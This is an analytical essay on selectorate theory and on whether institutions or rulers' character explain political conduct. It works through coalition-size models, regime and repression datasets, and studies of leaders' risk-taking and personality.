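# Selectorate theory and whether institutions or character explain how rulers behave

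## Two kinds of explanation for how rulers behave

Some rulers build schools and honest courts, and leave when they lose an election, while others loot the treasury and kill their critics. Institutional explanations attribute this difference to the rules and incentives of the office, which would affect anyone who held it. Psychological explanations attribute it to the ruler's character, or to what holding power does to a person. Selectorate theory is a modern institutional explanation that traces a ruler's conduct to the number of supporters he or she needs to stay in office (the "winning coalition") and the size of the pool they come from (the "selectorate").

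The disagreement affects how reformers should spend their effort. If rules mostly explain how rulers behave, reformers should focus on elections, courts and audits, and worry less about who wins. If character mostly explains it, a good constitution may fail under a bad ruler. Most people would probably say that both matter, which is reasonable but vague unless they specify how much each matters and when.

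### Hume, Madison and Acton

The institutional view is much older than political science. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is "a knave" who cares only for his private interest, and should arrange the offices so that this interest serves the public. Otherwise, Hume thought, people's liberty depends on their rulers' goodwill, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase.

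Hume called the maxim that people are knaves true in politics but "false in fact". He admitted that this was strange and gave two reasons why the maxim holds in politics. People who act as a group lose the restraint of honour, because their own party will approve of whatever helps the party. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the whole body acts as though no member cared about the public.

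Hume saw that the argument from majorities does not apply to a single ruler. One person, either a king or a minister, always holds the power of the crown, and such people vary in ambition, ability and courage. The same legal powers can therefore be too great in one person's hands and too small in another's. In a large assembly these differences roughly average out. So the essay best known for the knave maxim also gives a reason to expect character to matter most where one person rules alone.

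James Madison and Hamilton both claimed to have written *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, but the internal evidence favours Madison. The essay proposes giving the members of each branch of government both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An official who guards the powers of his own office out of pride then also protects the public, whatever he thinks of the public. Madison made an exception for judges. Because they need unusual qualifications, and permanent tenure soon frees them from dependence on whoever appointed them, he wanted a method of appointment that would find people with those qualifications.

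Thirteen days later, in *The Federalist 57*, Madison wrote that a constitution should aim first to obtain wise and virtuous rulers, and then to keep them virtuous while they hold office. The modern terms are selection, which determines the kinds of people who reach office, and sanctioning, which means rewarding or removing officials for what they did. Madison expected voters to choose people of some merit and the winners to feel grateful. But he thought these safeguards "very insufficient" without frequent elections, because exercising power could erase the feelings a representative brought to office.

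That worry is now most familiar from Lord Acton, who wrote to the historian Mandell Creighton in April 1887 about how to judge popes and kings. Creighton wanted to presume in their favour. Acton replied, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that any presumption should run against the powerful and grow with their power, since "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. His evidence was a long list of rulers and churchmen, including Henry VIII and Calvin, but the list cannot show whether they were bad before they held office or became bad because of it. It also fits an institutional explanation fairly well, since Acton himself remarked that such people escaped legal responsibility.

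### Four claims about power

Between them, these writers made at least four distinct claims, which people often conflate when they argue about power. Suppose a president abolishes the audit office and a provincial governor then starts taking bribes.

The incentive claim is that almost any governor would have done the same once the risk of getting caught fell. The selection claim is that the post had attracted someone who wanted money, or that the process of reaching it had favoured someone ruthless. The change-in-office claim is that the governor arrived honest and became corrupt after years of deference and impunity. The revelation claim is that the governor had been willing to steal all along but the auditors had prevented it, whereas a better person would have stayed honest without them. Hume's remark about the crown comes close to the revelation claim, though he wrote about ambition and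 ability more than about vice.

The incentive claim explains rulers' behavior by institutions, while the claim that office changes people explains it by psychology. The other two claims, selection and revelation, involve both. Selection works through character, but the rules of entry help decide what kinds of people gain office. Revelation requires both a weak rule and a person inclined to exploit it.

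All four can explain the corrupt governor after the fact. They make different predictions about what would happen if the same person governed under new rules, or if a new person governed under the same rules.

| Claim | Same person, new rules | Same rules, new person |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Conduct changes soon after the rules do, for better or worse | Conduct stays much the same |
| Selection | Conduct stays the same, and new rules matter only for who gets in next | People who rose by the same route behave alike, while someone who arrives by accident may not |
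| Change in office | Conduct worsens gradually as power grows, and recovers slowly, if at all, when the rules tighten | Each newcomer starts out better than the predecessor ended, then declines |
| Revelation | Looser rules make some people worse and leave others as they were | People look alike under tight rules and differ widely under loose ones |

Neither comparison is enough alone. Leopold II, for instance, ruled Belgium under a constitution and the Congo with almost no constraint, and he behaved very differently in the two places. This counts against the simple view that a bad man behaves badly everywhere. But it fits the incentive claim and the revelation claim equally well, because one ruler's behavior doesn't show what other people would have done in the Congo. Separating those two claims requires comparing several people under the same loose rules.

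Timing helps test the claim that holding office changes a ruler's character. A new incentive should affect conduct about as soon as the ruler understands it, while the erosion of character should take longer and outlast the conditions that caused it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since rulers may need years to discover what they can get away with.

It is also hard to change the ruler or the rules while holding the other fixed. A new ruler may rewrite the rules within months, and rules often change because the people in power wanted them to. The most informative cases are therefore those where something outside the ruler's control causes the change.

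### How political scientists score regimes and repression

Many studies skip these comparisons and instead test whether governments behave better in countries with more accountable institutions. Most of their numerical data on institutions comes from two datasets.

The older is Polity. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*, it covers 167 countries, with scores from 1800 to 2018 on a scale from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). Scores of +6 and above count as democracies, scores of −6 and below as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes. Coders give each country up to ten points for democracy and up to ten for autocracy, then subtract the autocracy points from the democracy points. According to the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, a country can earn two democracy points for electing its chief executive,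 one for keeping the contest open, three for competitive political participation, and four, the most for any item, for constraints on the executive. Civil liberties do not enter the score.

To check how consistent its coders were, the Polity IV team compared scores for 148 countries that had no regime change in 1999 with their scores from the previous round. Half were identical, and 88 percent were within two points. That is decent agreement, but the most common discrepancies were in constraints on the executive, the component that matters most for an institutional explanation.

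V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, relies on outside experts instead. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of more than 5,000 experts and 531 indicators. Usually five experts rate each country and year. Some of them also rate other countries or invented cases, which lets a statistical model estimate which experts are strict, lenient or unreliable. V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty with each estimate. One weakness, which Seraphine Maerz of the University of Melbourne has raised, is that the experts do not record the facts they base their scores on.

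V-Dem's method of combining indicators makes it hard for a government to score well with institutions that exist only on paper. Its electoral democracy index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Half of the index is a weighted average of the parts, and the other half is their product. A country with elected officials and universal suffrage (1 on each) but only 0.2 each for clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression has a weighted average of 0.4 and a product of 0.008, so its index is about 0.2.

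The usual measure of repressive conduct is the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1 to 5 and starts in 1976. It covers state violence against people's physical integrity, such as killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. Haschke (2019) describes the levels in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook*. At level 1 the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. At level 3 political imprisonment is extensive, and political murder may be common. At level 4 murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life but mainly affect people who take an interest in politics, and at level 5 they extend to the whole population. At least two coders read each country's annual report from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch or the US State Department and score the country on that evidence alone. They agree about 80 percent of the time, and a coder who is unsure between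 two levels must choose the lower.

Coders for the Political Terror Scale count violence by state agents whatever the motive, so a policeman who beats a suspected thief counts along with one who beats a dissident. Haschke, who reserves "repression" for violence with political aims, therefore warns that the scale captures more than repression. The scale excludes abuses by soldiers abroad. Each set of reports gets its own score, and the scale team's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* cautions against averaging the scores to fill gaps. Information about human rights has also grown over time, as Clark (2010) stresses in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, so a country may look worse in later years partly because outsiders know more about it.

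### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Suppose countries with higher Polity or V-Dem scores have more schools and less torture. Their institutions may be the reason, but other factors could produce the same pattern.

Some other factor may shape both a country's regime and its schools and police. Coppedge and colleagues list economic development, colonial experience and political culture among the possible influences on the kind of regime a country has, and each could plausibly affect its schools and police too. Researchers can measure income and adjust for it, but colonial history and culture are much harder to measure.

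A ruler's character may also shape the institutions. A president who plans to steal has good reason to weaken the legislature first, while one with no such plans may leave it alone. Weak legislatures and theft would then occur together because character caused both. Researchers can do little to adjust for this statistically, because no dataset measures what rulers intended before they took office.

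The measures make this problem worse, because they record how power works in practice. Polity's coders gave the early Fifth Republic a lower democracy score than the United States because Charles de Gaulle, as French president, operated under only slight to moderate limits. They raised France's score in the 1980s, when President Mitterrand entered "cohabitation", sharing power with a government of his opponents. The Center for Systemic Peace scored the United States at +8 for 2021 and at 0 from 20 January 2025, with executive authority coded as unlimited. The Center cites a Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity, which did change the rules, but it also stresses that Polity measures "political practices rather than promises". V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* was less severe. It removed the country from the liberal democracies, though Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem still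 classes it as an electoral democracy. Scoring practice is sensible for describing a regime, but it makes it harder to separate the office from its occupant, because the office's score already reflects some of the occupant's behaviour.

Some regime indices include the behavior they are used to explain. V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation* lists freedom from torture and political killings among the components of the liberal democracy index, so a study that used the index to predict repression would partly be predicting repression from itself. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, found a similar overlap in Polity, where one category of political competition covers rivalry so violent that it can include civil war. The Political Terror Scale has a milder version of this problem, because its description of level 5 refers to leaders who place no limits on how they pursue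 their goals, which is close to Polity's category of unlimited executive authority. Researchers can avoid much of this overlap by using narrower components, such as the rules for choosing the executive, but these give a less complete picture of the regime.

Proving that institutions cause better conduct would still leave open how they do it. Competitive elections might restrain bad people in office, or they might keep such people out, and Madison hoped for both. Country-level data combine the two effects. Following one official through a change of rules excludes the second effect, because the same person is in office before and after.

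## Selectorate theory: how coalition size shapes a ruler's choices

Selectorate theory applies Hume's maxim to every kind of government. The political scientists who developed it, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, assume that all rulers want the same things, which leaves out differences in character. They then work out how far differences in the rules could explain differences in how rulers behave. If the theory can still predict which rulers build schools and which loot the treasury, an institutional explanation may need very little psychology.

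*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a country's institutions with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's supporters. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group of them that can keep the leader in office.

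### What rulers want and how they can lose office

Rulers in the model want first to keep office and, once it is safe, to control as much spare revenue as possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that a politician needs office to achieve any other political end. This is a good reason to think that rulers value office, but a weaker one to think that they put it above everything else, since a reformer may knowingly lose an election over a policy.

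The ruler has revenue R and can spend it on two kinds of goods. Public goods, such as security or the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country, while private goods, such as cash, contracts or impunity, go only to members of the coalition. The ruler keeps whatever is left.

A change in W can change a ruler's choice even if the ruler's character stays the same. Suppose $1,000 would buy either a public good worth $20 to everyone or $1,000 of private goods. A ruler with ten essential supporters can give each of them $100 in private goods, which they prefer to the public good. With 100 supporters, each share falls to $10, and they would prefer the public good. The switch comes at 50 supporters, when each share is worth $20.

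The full model repeats the same contest indefinitely. In each round, the incumbent names a coalition and announces how much of each kind of good it will get. A challenger then names a rival coalition, which must include at least one member of the incumbent's, and makes a counter-offer. Each member of the selectorate picks a side, and the winner provides the goods he or she offered. The incumbent loses power only if fewer than W members of the incumbent's coalition stay loyal and the challenger gathers at least W supporters.

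Members of the selectorate also have an "affinity" for some leaders over others, for reasons that range from friendship to ideology. Affinity is very small in the model, so it only breaks ties. Everyone knows who has an affinity for the incumbent, but nobody knows who has one for the challenger until the challenger takes power. The new ruler then drops the people who carried out the takeover and rebuilds the coalition from those with the highest affinity.

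A challenger's main difficulty is that no promise to keep defectors in the coalition after the first round is binding. The challenger can promise them the whole treasury in that round, because they collect at once, but each has only a W/S chance of a permanent place. The incumbent's supporters already have their places, so they will stay for less than the challenger offers. This is called the loyalty norm, although supporters need not feel loyal. It is strongest when W is small relative to S, because a defector will then probably lose a valuable stream of private goods.

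The W/S chance assumes that plotters cannot tell whom the new ruler will keep. Officers who trained together may know this quite well, and a challenger could recruit friends more easily if they were sure of their places. The loyalty norm should therefore be weaker among close-knit insiders than the formula implies.

### Where juntas, autocracies and democracies fall

In a military junta both numbers are small, because a few generals keep the leader in power and only senior officers could replace those generals. Hereditary monarchies look similar. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope, according to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001).

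An autocracy with rigged elections combines a small winning coalition (W) with a large selectorate (S). Nearly any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence, so the leadership could easily replace a disloyal official. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal suffrage, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. Selectorate theorists also count Leopold II's Congo among the regimes with tiny coalitions.

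In a democracy both numbers are large. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, and George Bush won about 38 percent. The 2001 article suggests that Clinton's essential coalition may therefore have been only slightly larger than 38 percent of voters.

W can be much smaller than a country's election law suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that in many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so politicians need to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. They make the same point about Mayor Daley's Chicago and about Mexico under the PRI, the party that held its presidency until 2000. This refinement is sensible, but it makes W harder to observe. If a democracy provides poor public services, someone can always suggest afterwards that its real coalition was small.

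### A simplified version with numbers

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) gives a version with a specific formula for what supporters want. The version below simplifies it further by fixing revenue and leaving out revolutions. Each supporter's utility is √g + √x, where g is the amount of the public good and x is the supporter's private payment. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either good adds less utility than the one before. The public good costs p per unit, so the ruler's total spending is M = pg + Wx.

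One more dollar of public spending buys 1/p units and raises each supporter's utility by 1/(2p√g). One more dollar of private spending gives each supporter 1/W dollars and raises utility by 1/(2W√x). The ruler gets the most support for the money when these gains are equal, which requires p√g = W√x. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the ratio of public to private spending, pg/(Wx) = W/p. Public goods therefore take a share W/(W+p) of the total.

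A place in the coalition gives a supporter utility v(M) when the ruler spends M in this way. Because p√g = W√x, the private part √x makes up a fraction p/(W+p) of v(M). Both g and x are proportional to M, so v is proportional to √M, and v(M)/v(R) = √(M/R).

**What a defector gains and loses.** The challenger's best offer is to spend all of R in the first round, which gives a defector v(R) instead of v(M). In later rounds the challenger would spend M like any other incumbent. The defector would still get the public good but only a W/S chance of the private payment, and so would lose (1−W/S)√x per round on average. If supporters give the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one, all later rounds together have a weight of k = δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ).

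**How much the ruler must spend.** A supporter stays if the immediate gain from defecting is no larger than the later loss. The ruler spends just enough to make them equal:

v(R) − v(M) = k(1−W/S)√x

Replacing √x with v(M)·p/(W+p) and collecting terms gives

v(M)·[1 + k(1−W/S)·p/(W+p)] = v(R)

Dividing by v(R) and the bracket, and then squaring, gives the share of revenue that the ruler must spend:

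M/R = 1/[1 + k(1−W/S)·p/(W+p)]²

With p = 100 and k = 1, the autocracy in the table below has a 1−W/S of 0.99 and a p/(W+p) of 100/110, so the bracket equals 1.9. Its square is 3.61, and 1/3.61 is about 28 percent. Discretion is the share of revenue left over.

| Regime | W | S | Revenue the ruler must spend | Public goods' share of that spending | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with rigged elections | 10 | 1,000 | 28% | 9% | 72% |
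| Junta | 10 | 20 | 47% | 9% | 53% |
| Democracy | 500 | 1,000 | 85% | 83% | 15% |

The autocracy and the junta have winning coalitions of the same size (W), so their rulers divide spending in the same way. They differ only in how much the ruler must pay each supporter to stay loyal. With revenue of $1 million, a supporter receives about $25,000 in the autocracy and $43,000 in the junta, because a junta member who defects has an even chance of a place in the next leader's coalition. In the democracy, each supporter gets about $284, and the ruler spends $710,000 on public goods, compared with $25,000 in the autocracy.

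The percentages are only illustrations, and they depend heavily on k. Setting k = 1 means that supporters care about the next round half as much as the present one. If they gave it a weight of 0.9, k would be 9, and the autocrat would need to spend only about 1 percent of revenue and the democrat 33 percent. The democrat would still spend more than the autocrat. Patience also works against the supporters, because the incumbent's advantage lies entirely in the future. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues single this out as a surprising result.

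### Public goods, corruption and time in office

The model predicts that rulers with larger coalitions provide more public goods, partly because they devote a larger share of their spending to them and partly because they spend more overall. A ruler's discretion falls as W rises and grows as S rises. These results hold only while W is at most about half of S. Above that, the predictions about W reverse, because a ruler can survive by denying the challenger a coalition. If a challenger needs 700 supporters out of 1,000, the ruler needs to hold only 301, and raising W further shrinks that group.

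Corruption has three sources in the theory. A ruler with a small coalition gains little from fighting it, because honest administration is a public good. Such a ruler may also let supporters steal as a form of payment. Where the state is weak, this can be cheaper than collecting taxes and handing out the money. Third, the ruler can take the spare revenue personally. Only this third source requires a greedy ruler, since the first two could occur under a leader who never took a bribe.

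The prediction that autocrats stay in office longer than democrats is less secure because it does not follow from the model alone. In the model no incumbent ever loses, since every incumbent can match the best offer a challenger could make. To explain the difference, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add the hypothesis that spare revenue serves as a reserve for emergencies. They report that autocrats last about twice as long on average. They also suggest that supporters learn only gradually whether a new autocrat will keep them, which would make the early years dangerous and the later ones safe.

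As supporters become surer of their places, they have more to lose by defecting, so the ruler can give them less. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) report in *Political Life Cycles* that total benefits, public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in office, while the private share of benefits rises. The psychological view that power corrupts predicts much the same pattern, so such a decline is not, on its own, evidence that the ruler's character has changed.

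### Which rules rulers would choose

A ruler who could set both numbers would choose a small W and a large S. The small W makes private goods an efficient way to reward supporters, and the large S makes those supporters easy to replace. This gives an autocrat a reason to hold elections with universal suffrage and then rig them. Every insider can see from the vote that there are many possible substitutes.

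People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want a large W and a smaller S. For coalition members, a larger coalition divides the private goods among more people, but it also weakens the loyalty norm and forces the ruler to spend more. In the simplified version, with S at 1,000 and revenue at $1 million, a supporter's utility is about 175 when W is 10, falls to about 96 when W is 150, and recovers slightly to 101 when W is 500. An insider in the coalition of 150 would gain either from a purge that spared him or from a move to democracy.

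Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this curve to explain how a king and his court might come to disagree. While the court is small, both want to keep it small. Once it has grown past the curve's lowest point, further growth benefits the courtiers but still not the king.

Selectorate theory also affects how to interpret the link between bad rulers and weak institutions. It implies that even presidents with no plans to steal would like a weaker legislature, because it would make them safer in office. If so, weak institutions are better evidence of who had the opportunity to weaken them than of what that person intended.

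### Coups, revolts and purges

Most supporters oppose a purge because any of them might be a victim, so a ruler does better to carry it out by surprise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called the country's leading officials together, announced a plot that was probably fictional, and named 68 members one at a time. Guards led them out, and the officials who remained began to cheer. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

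The 2008 model adds the threat of a popular revolt. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people better off but also help them organise against the ruler. When W is very small, people have good reason to rebel but little ability. When W is large, they could organise easily but are fairly content. Revolt is a danger between these extremes, at coalition sizes from 39 to 662 in the model's numerical example. A ruler in that range can restrict public goods until a revolt becomes impractical, or provide enough of them to make it unattractive.

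When rulers restrict people's freedom to meet and communicate, people produce less and tax revenue falls. Oil revenue and foreign aid offset much of that loss. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect rulers with small coalitions and plenty of oil or aid money to respond to unrest by restricting these freedoms and then narrowing the regime, whereas they expect rulers who depend on taxes to be more likely to open it up.

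*Political Succession* (2017) later added coups and shocks such as illness to the model. In the model, a ruler who expects a coup shrinks the coalition by removing disloyal members, while one who expects a mass revolt widens it. Supporters stop relying on future payments from a ruler who is dying. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army through an economic collapse, and the authors attribute his fall to declining health and fear that his wife would succeed him.

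Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested this on 162 countries. They estimated the yearly risk of a coup and of a revolution from factors such as protest, economic growth and the leader's health, then compared those risks with changes in coalition size over three years. A ten-percentage-point rise in coup risk was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in coalition size (W), which is measured from 0 to 1. The same rise in revolution risk was associated with an increase of about 0.014. Estimated risks predicted the direction of change better than actual coups and revolutions did.

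The directions fit the theory, but I would not put much weight on the result alone. The factors used to estimate the risks explain less than a tenth of the variation in coups and revolutions. The authors expect this, because rulers who see a threat coming usually prevent it, an idea that *Anticipating Instability* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2026) develops into a general theory. That is plausible, but it means that failing to predict coups cannot count against the theory. Their measure of W also comes from V-Dem's scores for party freedom, election monitoring and the like, so replacing 68 Baathists with 68 others might not change it.

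### Does the public-goods result depend on how the model is built?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, accept that coalition size matters but argue that the link between inclusive regimes and public goods rests on a few peculiar modelling choices, which the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Using simpler models with the same core assumptions, they conclude that leaders of inclusive regimes need not rely on public goods to stay in office, though these leaders may be more likely to provide club goods. A club good is one that a group can share but outsiders cannot use, such as a clinic that admits only party members.

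The original model has no club goods. Its rulers can choose only between benefits for the whole country and payments that they must divide among supporters. This restriction matters a great deal, as the simplified version shows. Suppose a ruler could limit the public good to the coalition at no extra cost. Supporters would value it just as much, but a defector would now risk losing it along with the private payment. The whole of v(M) would be at stake, instead of the fraction p/(W+p), and the required spending would become

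M/R = 1/[1 + k(1−W/S)]²

For the democracy in the table, this lowers required spending from 85 to 44 percent of revenue. A ruler who cares only about office and spare money would therefore choose the club good whenever it was available at a similar price. The larger coalition still gets more shared benefits, but the other half of the country gets none.

This objection seems strong for spending that rulers can direct to their supporters, and weak for national defence or clean air, which they cannot withhold from everyone else. A secret ballot makes it hard for rulers to know who their supporters are, but they can still direct roads, schools and subsidies to loyal regions.

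The result also depends on how willing supporters are to accept one kind of benefit in place of the other. Replace the square roots with logarithms, so that utility is ln g + ln x. An extra dollar of public spending now adds 1/(pg), and an extra dollar of private spending adds 1/(Wx). Setting these equal gives pg = Wx, so the ruler spends exactly half on public goods whether W is 10 or 10 million. (This check covers only the division of spending. The loyalty calculation would break down, because ln 0 makes exclusion infinitely bad.)

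With a utility of −1/g − 1/x, which makes the two goods even poorer substitutes, the public share falls as the coalition grows. At p = 100, the share drops from 76 percent when W is 10 to 31 percent when W is 500. Each added supporter makes private payments more expensive, and if supporters insist on them anyway, the ruler has to spend more of the budget on them.

At the other extreme, the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* treat the two goods as perfect substitutes. The public good is all or nothing, costs p and is worth 1 to each citizen. The ruler buys it only if p is less than W, even though the country would benefit whenever p is less than the total population. So the original prediction requires supporters who will readily trade private payments for public goods, but it does not require square roots.

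The formal claim in the 2002 paper still holds in the logarithmic version. It concerns the amount of public goods relative to each supporter's private payment, and that ratio, g/x, equals W/p, which rises with W. The paper's stronger claim, that public goods take up a larger share of spending, does not follow without a further assumption about what supporters want. In a test using government budgets, a flat public share of spending would therefore contradict the square-root version but not the logarithmic one.

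### How rulers spend their discretionary money

The model counts revenue that the ruler does not need to stay in power as a benefit to the ruler, but it does not determine whether the ruler spends it on, for example, a palace or hospitals. This omission is large, because such revenue makes up 72 percent of the total in the autocracy in the table.

A selfish autocrat there would spend about 3 percent of revenue on public goods. A public-spirited one could pay each supporter the same private amount as the selfish one does and spend the remaining revenue, about 75 percent of the total, on public goods. The supporters would have no new reason to defect, since they would enjoy the extra public goods too. In the democracy, the selfish ruler would spend 71 percent on public goods and the public-spirited one 86 percent. Rulers with very different characters would therefore behave fairly similarly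 in the democracy and very differently in the autocracy, as the revelation claim predicts.

This partly conflicts with the 2001 article, in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful public policies. The model supports the claim that it is not necessary, because a selfish democratic leader still provides public goods. The claim that it is not sufficient holds for a ruler who pays for schools with money taken from essential supporters, since that ruler may well lose office. It is much less convincing for a ruler who still has most of the revenue after paying those supporters.

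Even a generous autocrat might keep some money for a crisis, as the argument about tenure suggests, and a nervous one might keep a lot. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give no rule for the size of that reserve, or for what a ruler who feels safe will do with the rest.

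## Psychological explanations: the character of rulers and the effects of power

Selectorate theory leaves open what rulers do with money they do not need to stay in power, and psychological explanations start from that question. Defenders of these explanations argue that rulers differ in what they want and in how much risk they will take, either because they differed before they took office or because holding power changed them. These differences are hard to measure because heads of state rarely take personality tests, so researchers have had to rely on histories, biographies, expert opinions and counts of pronouns.

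### Leaders who took different risks

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that human nature cannot explain why countries go to war, because human nature stays the same while war and peace alternate. Byman and Pollack (2001) reply in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* that human nature varies a great deal from one person to the next. Some people are greedier, vainer or more aggressive than others, and such people sometimes rule. The same reply applies to any theory that gives all rulers the same goals.

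"Let Us Now Praise Great Men", by Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack, opens with an example from January 1762. Russian troops had sacked Berlin, and Frederick the Great of Prussia was close to defeat, when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised Frederick. He made peace at once and called the army home, which saved Prussia. Russia was an autocracy under both rulers, so a change of institutions does not explain the change in policy.

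Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafiz al-Asad of Syria make a more useful comparison, because they ruled at the same time under similar conditions. Both were dictators from minority communities in states with weak institutions. Both brutally suppressed the majority, set their officials against one another and cared above all about staying in power. In selectorate terms, each had a small winning coalition and a large selectorate. Yet Saddam attacked Iran in 1980, whereas Asad put off hard decisions for as long as he could. Asad alone among Syria's leaders opposed the invasion of Jordan in 1970, and he moved against his brother only after the brother tried to seize the government in 1984. When both men could no longer rely on the Soviet Union to balance the power of the United States, Saddam seized Kuwait in 1990 and Asad joined the coalition against him.

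Saddam and Asad both wanted most of all to survive, so the comparison does not contradict selectorate theory's main assumption about motives. They differed in their attitude to risk, which the model leaves out. An institutionalist could still object that their situations were not so alike. Iraq had far more oil, heavy debts from its war with Iran and a rich, nearly defenceless neighbour in Kuwait. Syria faced Israel, which had beaten it more than once, so some of Asad's caution may have been a sensible response to a stronger enemy.

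Byman and Pollack admit that they chose five "easy" cases in which the leader's influence was obvious. They use the cases to generate hypotheses, not to test them. They also judged personality from the historical record. The best evidence there that Saddam was reckless is that he started wars, so explaining the wars by his recklessness is circular. To avoid this problem, they suggest in a footnote that a leader's appetite for risk be judged by how he or she behaved before taking power.

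### What leaders did before they took office

Horowitz and Stam (2012) complained that recent research on leaders dealt almost entirely with institutions, and assembled the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. In the published version, *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, they report that the leaders most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. A plausible reason for the second result is that such soldiers learn to think of force as useful without learning how much harm it does.

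Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) then turned leaders' backgrounds, including military service, families, education and jobs, into a single risk score. They explain in *What Motivates Leaders to Go to War* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) that a leader's score affected the chance of war much more in autocracies than in democracies. This is what the revelation claim predicts, and it also fits the simplified selectorate model, in which a ruler's character matters little unless there is money to spare. Byman and Pollack had likewise proposed that the more power one person holds, the more that person's character matters in foreign policy.

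Unlike a historian's verdict, a service record was complete before the leader took office, so knowledge of later wars cannot bias it. But this does not show that the leader's experience caused those wars. Former rebels tend to take over countries that have recently had a civil war, and such countries often have hostile neighbours and weak civilian control of the army. A country that expects to fight may also prefer a soldier. Researchers can adjust for past conflicts and regime type, but not for everything that a party or a junta knew when it chose its leader. Studies of unexpected deaths in office handle this problem better, because such deaths change the ruler more or less at random. The results also concern only war, and do not show whether former rebels are more likely to steal or torture.

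### Do strongmen have distinctive personalities?

A more direct approach is to ask people who study a politician to describe his or her personality. Psychologists often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They sometimes add the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy (here meaning callousness and lack of remorse within the normal range).

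*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, using ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. About six scholars rated each candidate shortly after the election, using two statements for each trait and a scale from 0 to 4. Nai and Toros themselves labelled 14 of the candidates as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump.

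| Average rating (0–4) | Autocrats (14) | All other candidates (143) | Other right-wing candidates (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness, at 1.17 against 1.79 for everyone else, but did not differ reliably in conscientiousness or openness. The gap in psychopathy is larger than reported. Nai and Toros put it at 0.67 standard deviations, using a formula for groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, the same test result gives a gap of nearly 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of personality research.

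It is less clear what the gap measures. Duterte's open use of extrajudicial killings is a reason to call him both an autocrat and callous, so the label and the rating would be correlated even if the experts knew nothing about his private character. Nai and Toros point out that they never asked the experts who was an autocrat, which helps, but the labels and the ratings still draw on the same public conduct. The experts also leaned slightly left on average, while all 14 autocrats were on the right. Comparing the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates partly addresses this possible bias and reduces the psychopathy gap from 0.90 points to 0.50.

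The sample is also limited to 14 leaders who ran in competitive elections, including Benjamin Netanyahu and Narendra Modi but nobody from China or North Korea. The study therefore provides little evidence about rulers who need only a handful of supporters, the subject of selectorate theory's boldest predictions. Many of the 14 had already governed for years when the experts rated them, so the scores cannot show what they were like before they took office.

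Narcissism seems an especially weak explanation of bad rule. It was the highest-scoring trait among all the candidates, and both Emmanuel Macron and Putin scored above 3.5 on it. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership*, a 2025 comparison of the upbringings of Hitler, Putin and Trump, repeats a claim that most heads of state since the start of the 20th century were narcissists. If that is true, narcissism cannot explain much about why some ruled far worse than others.

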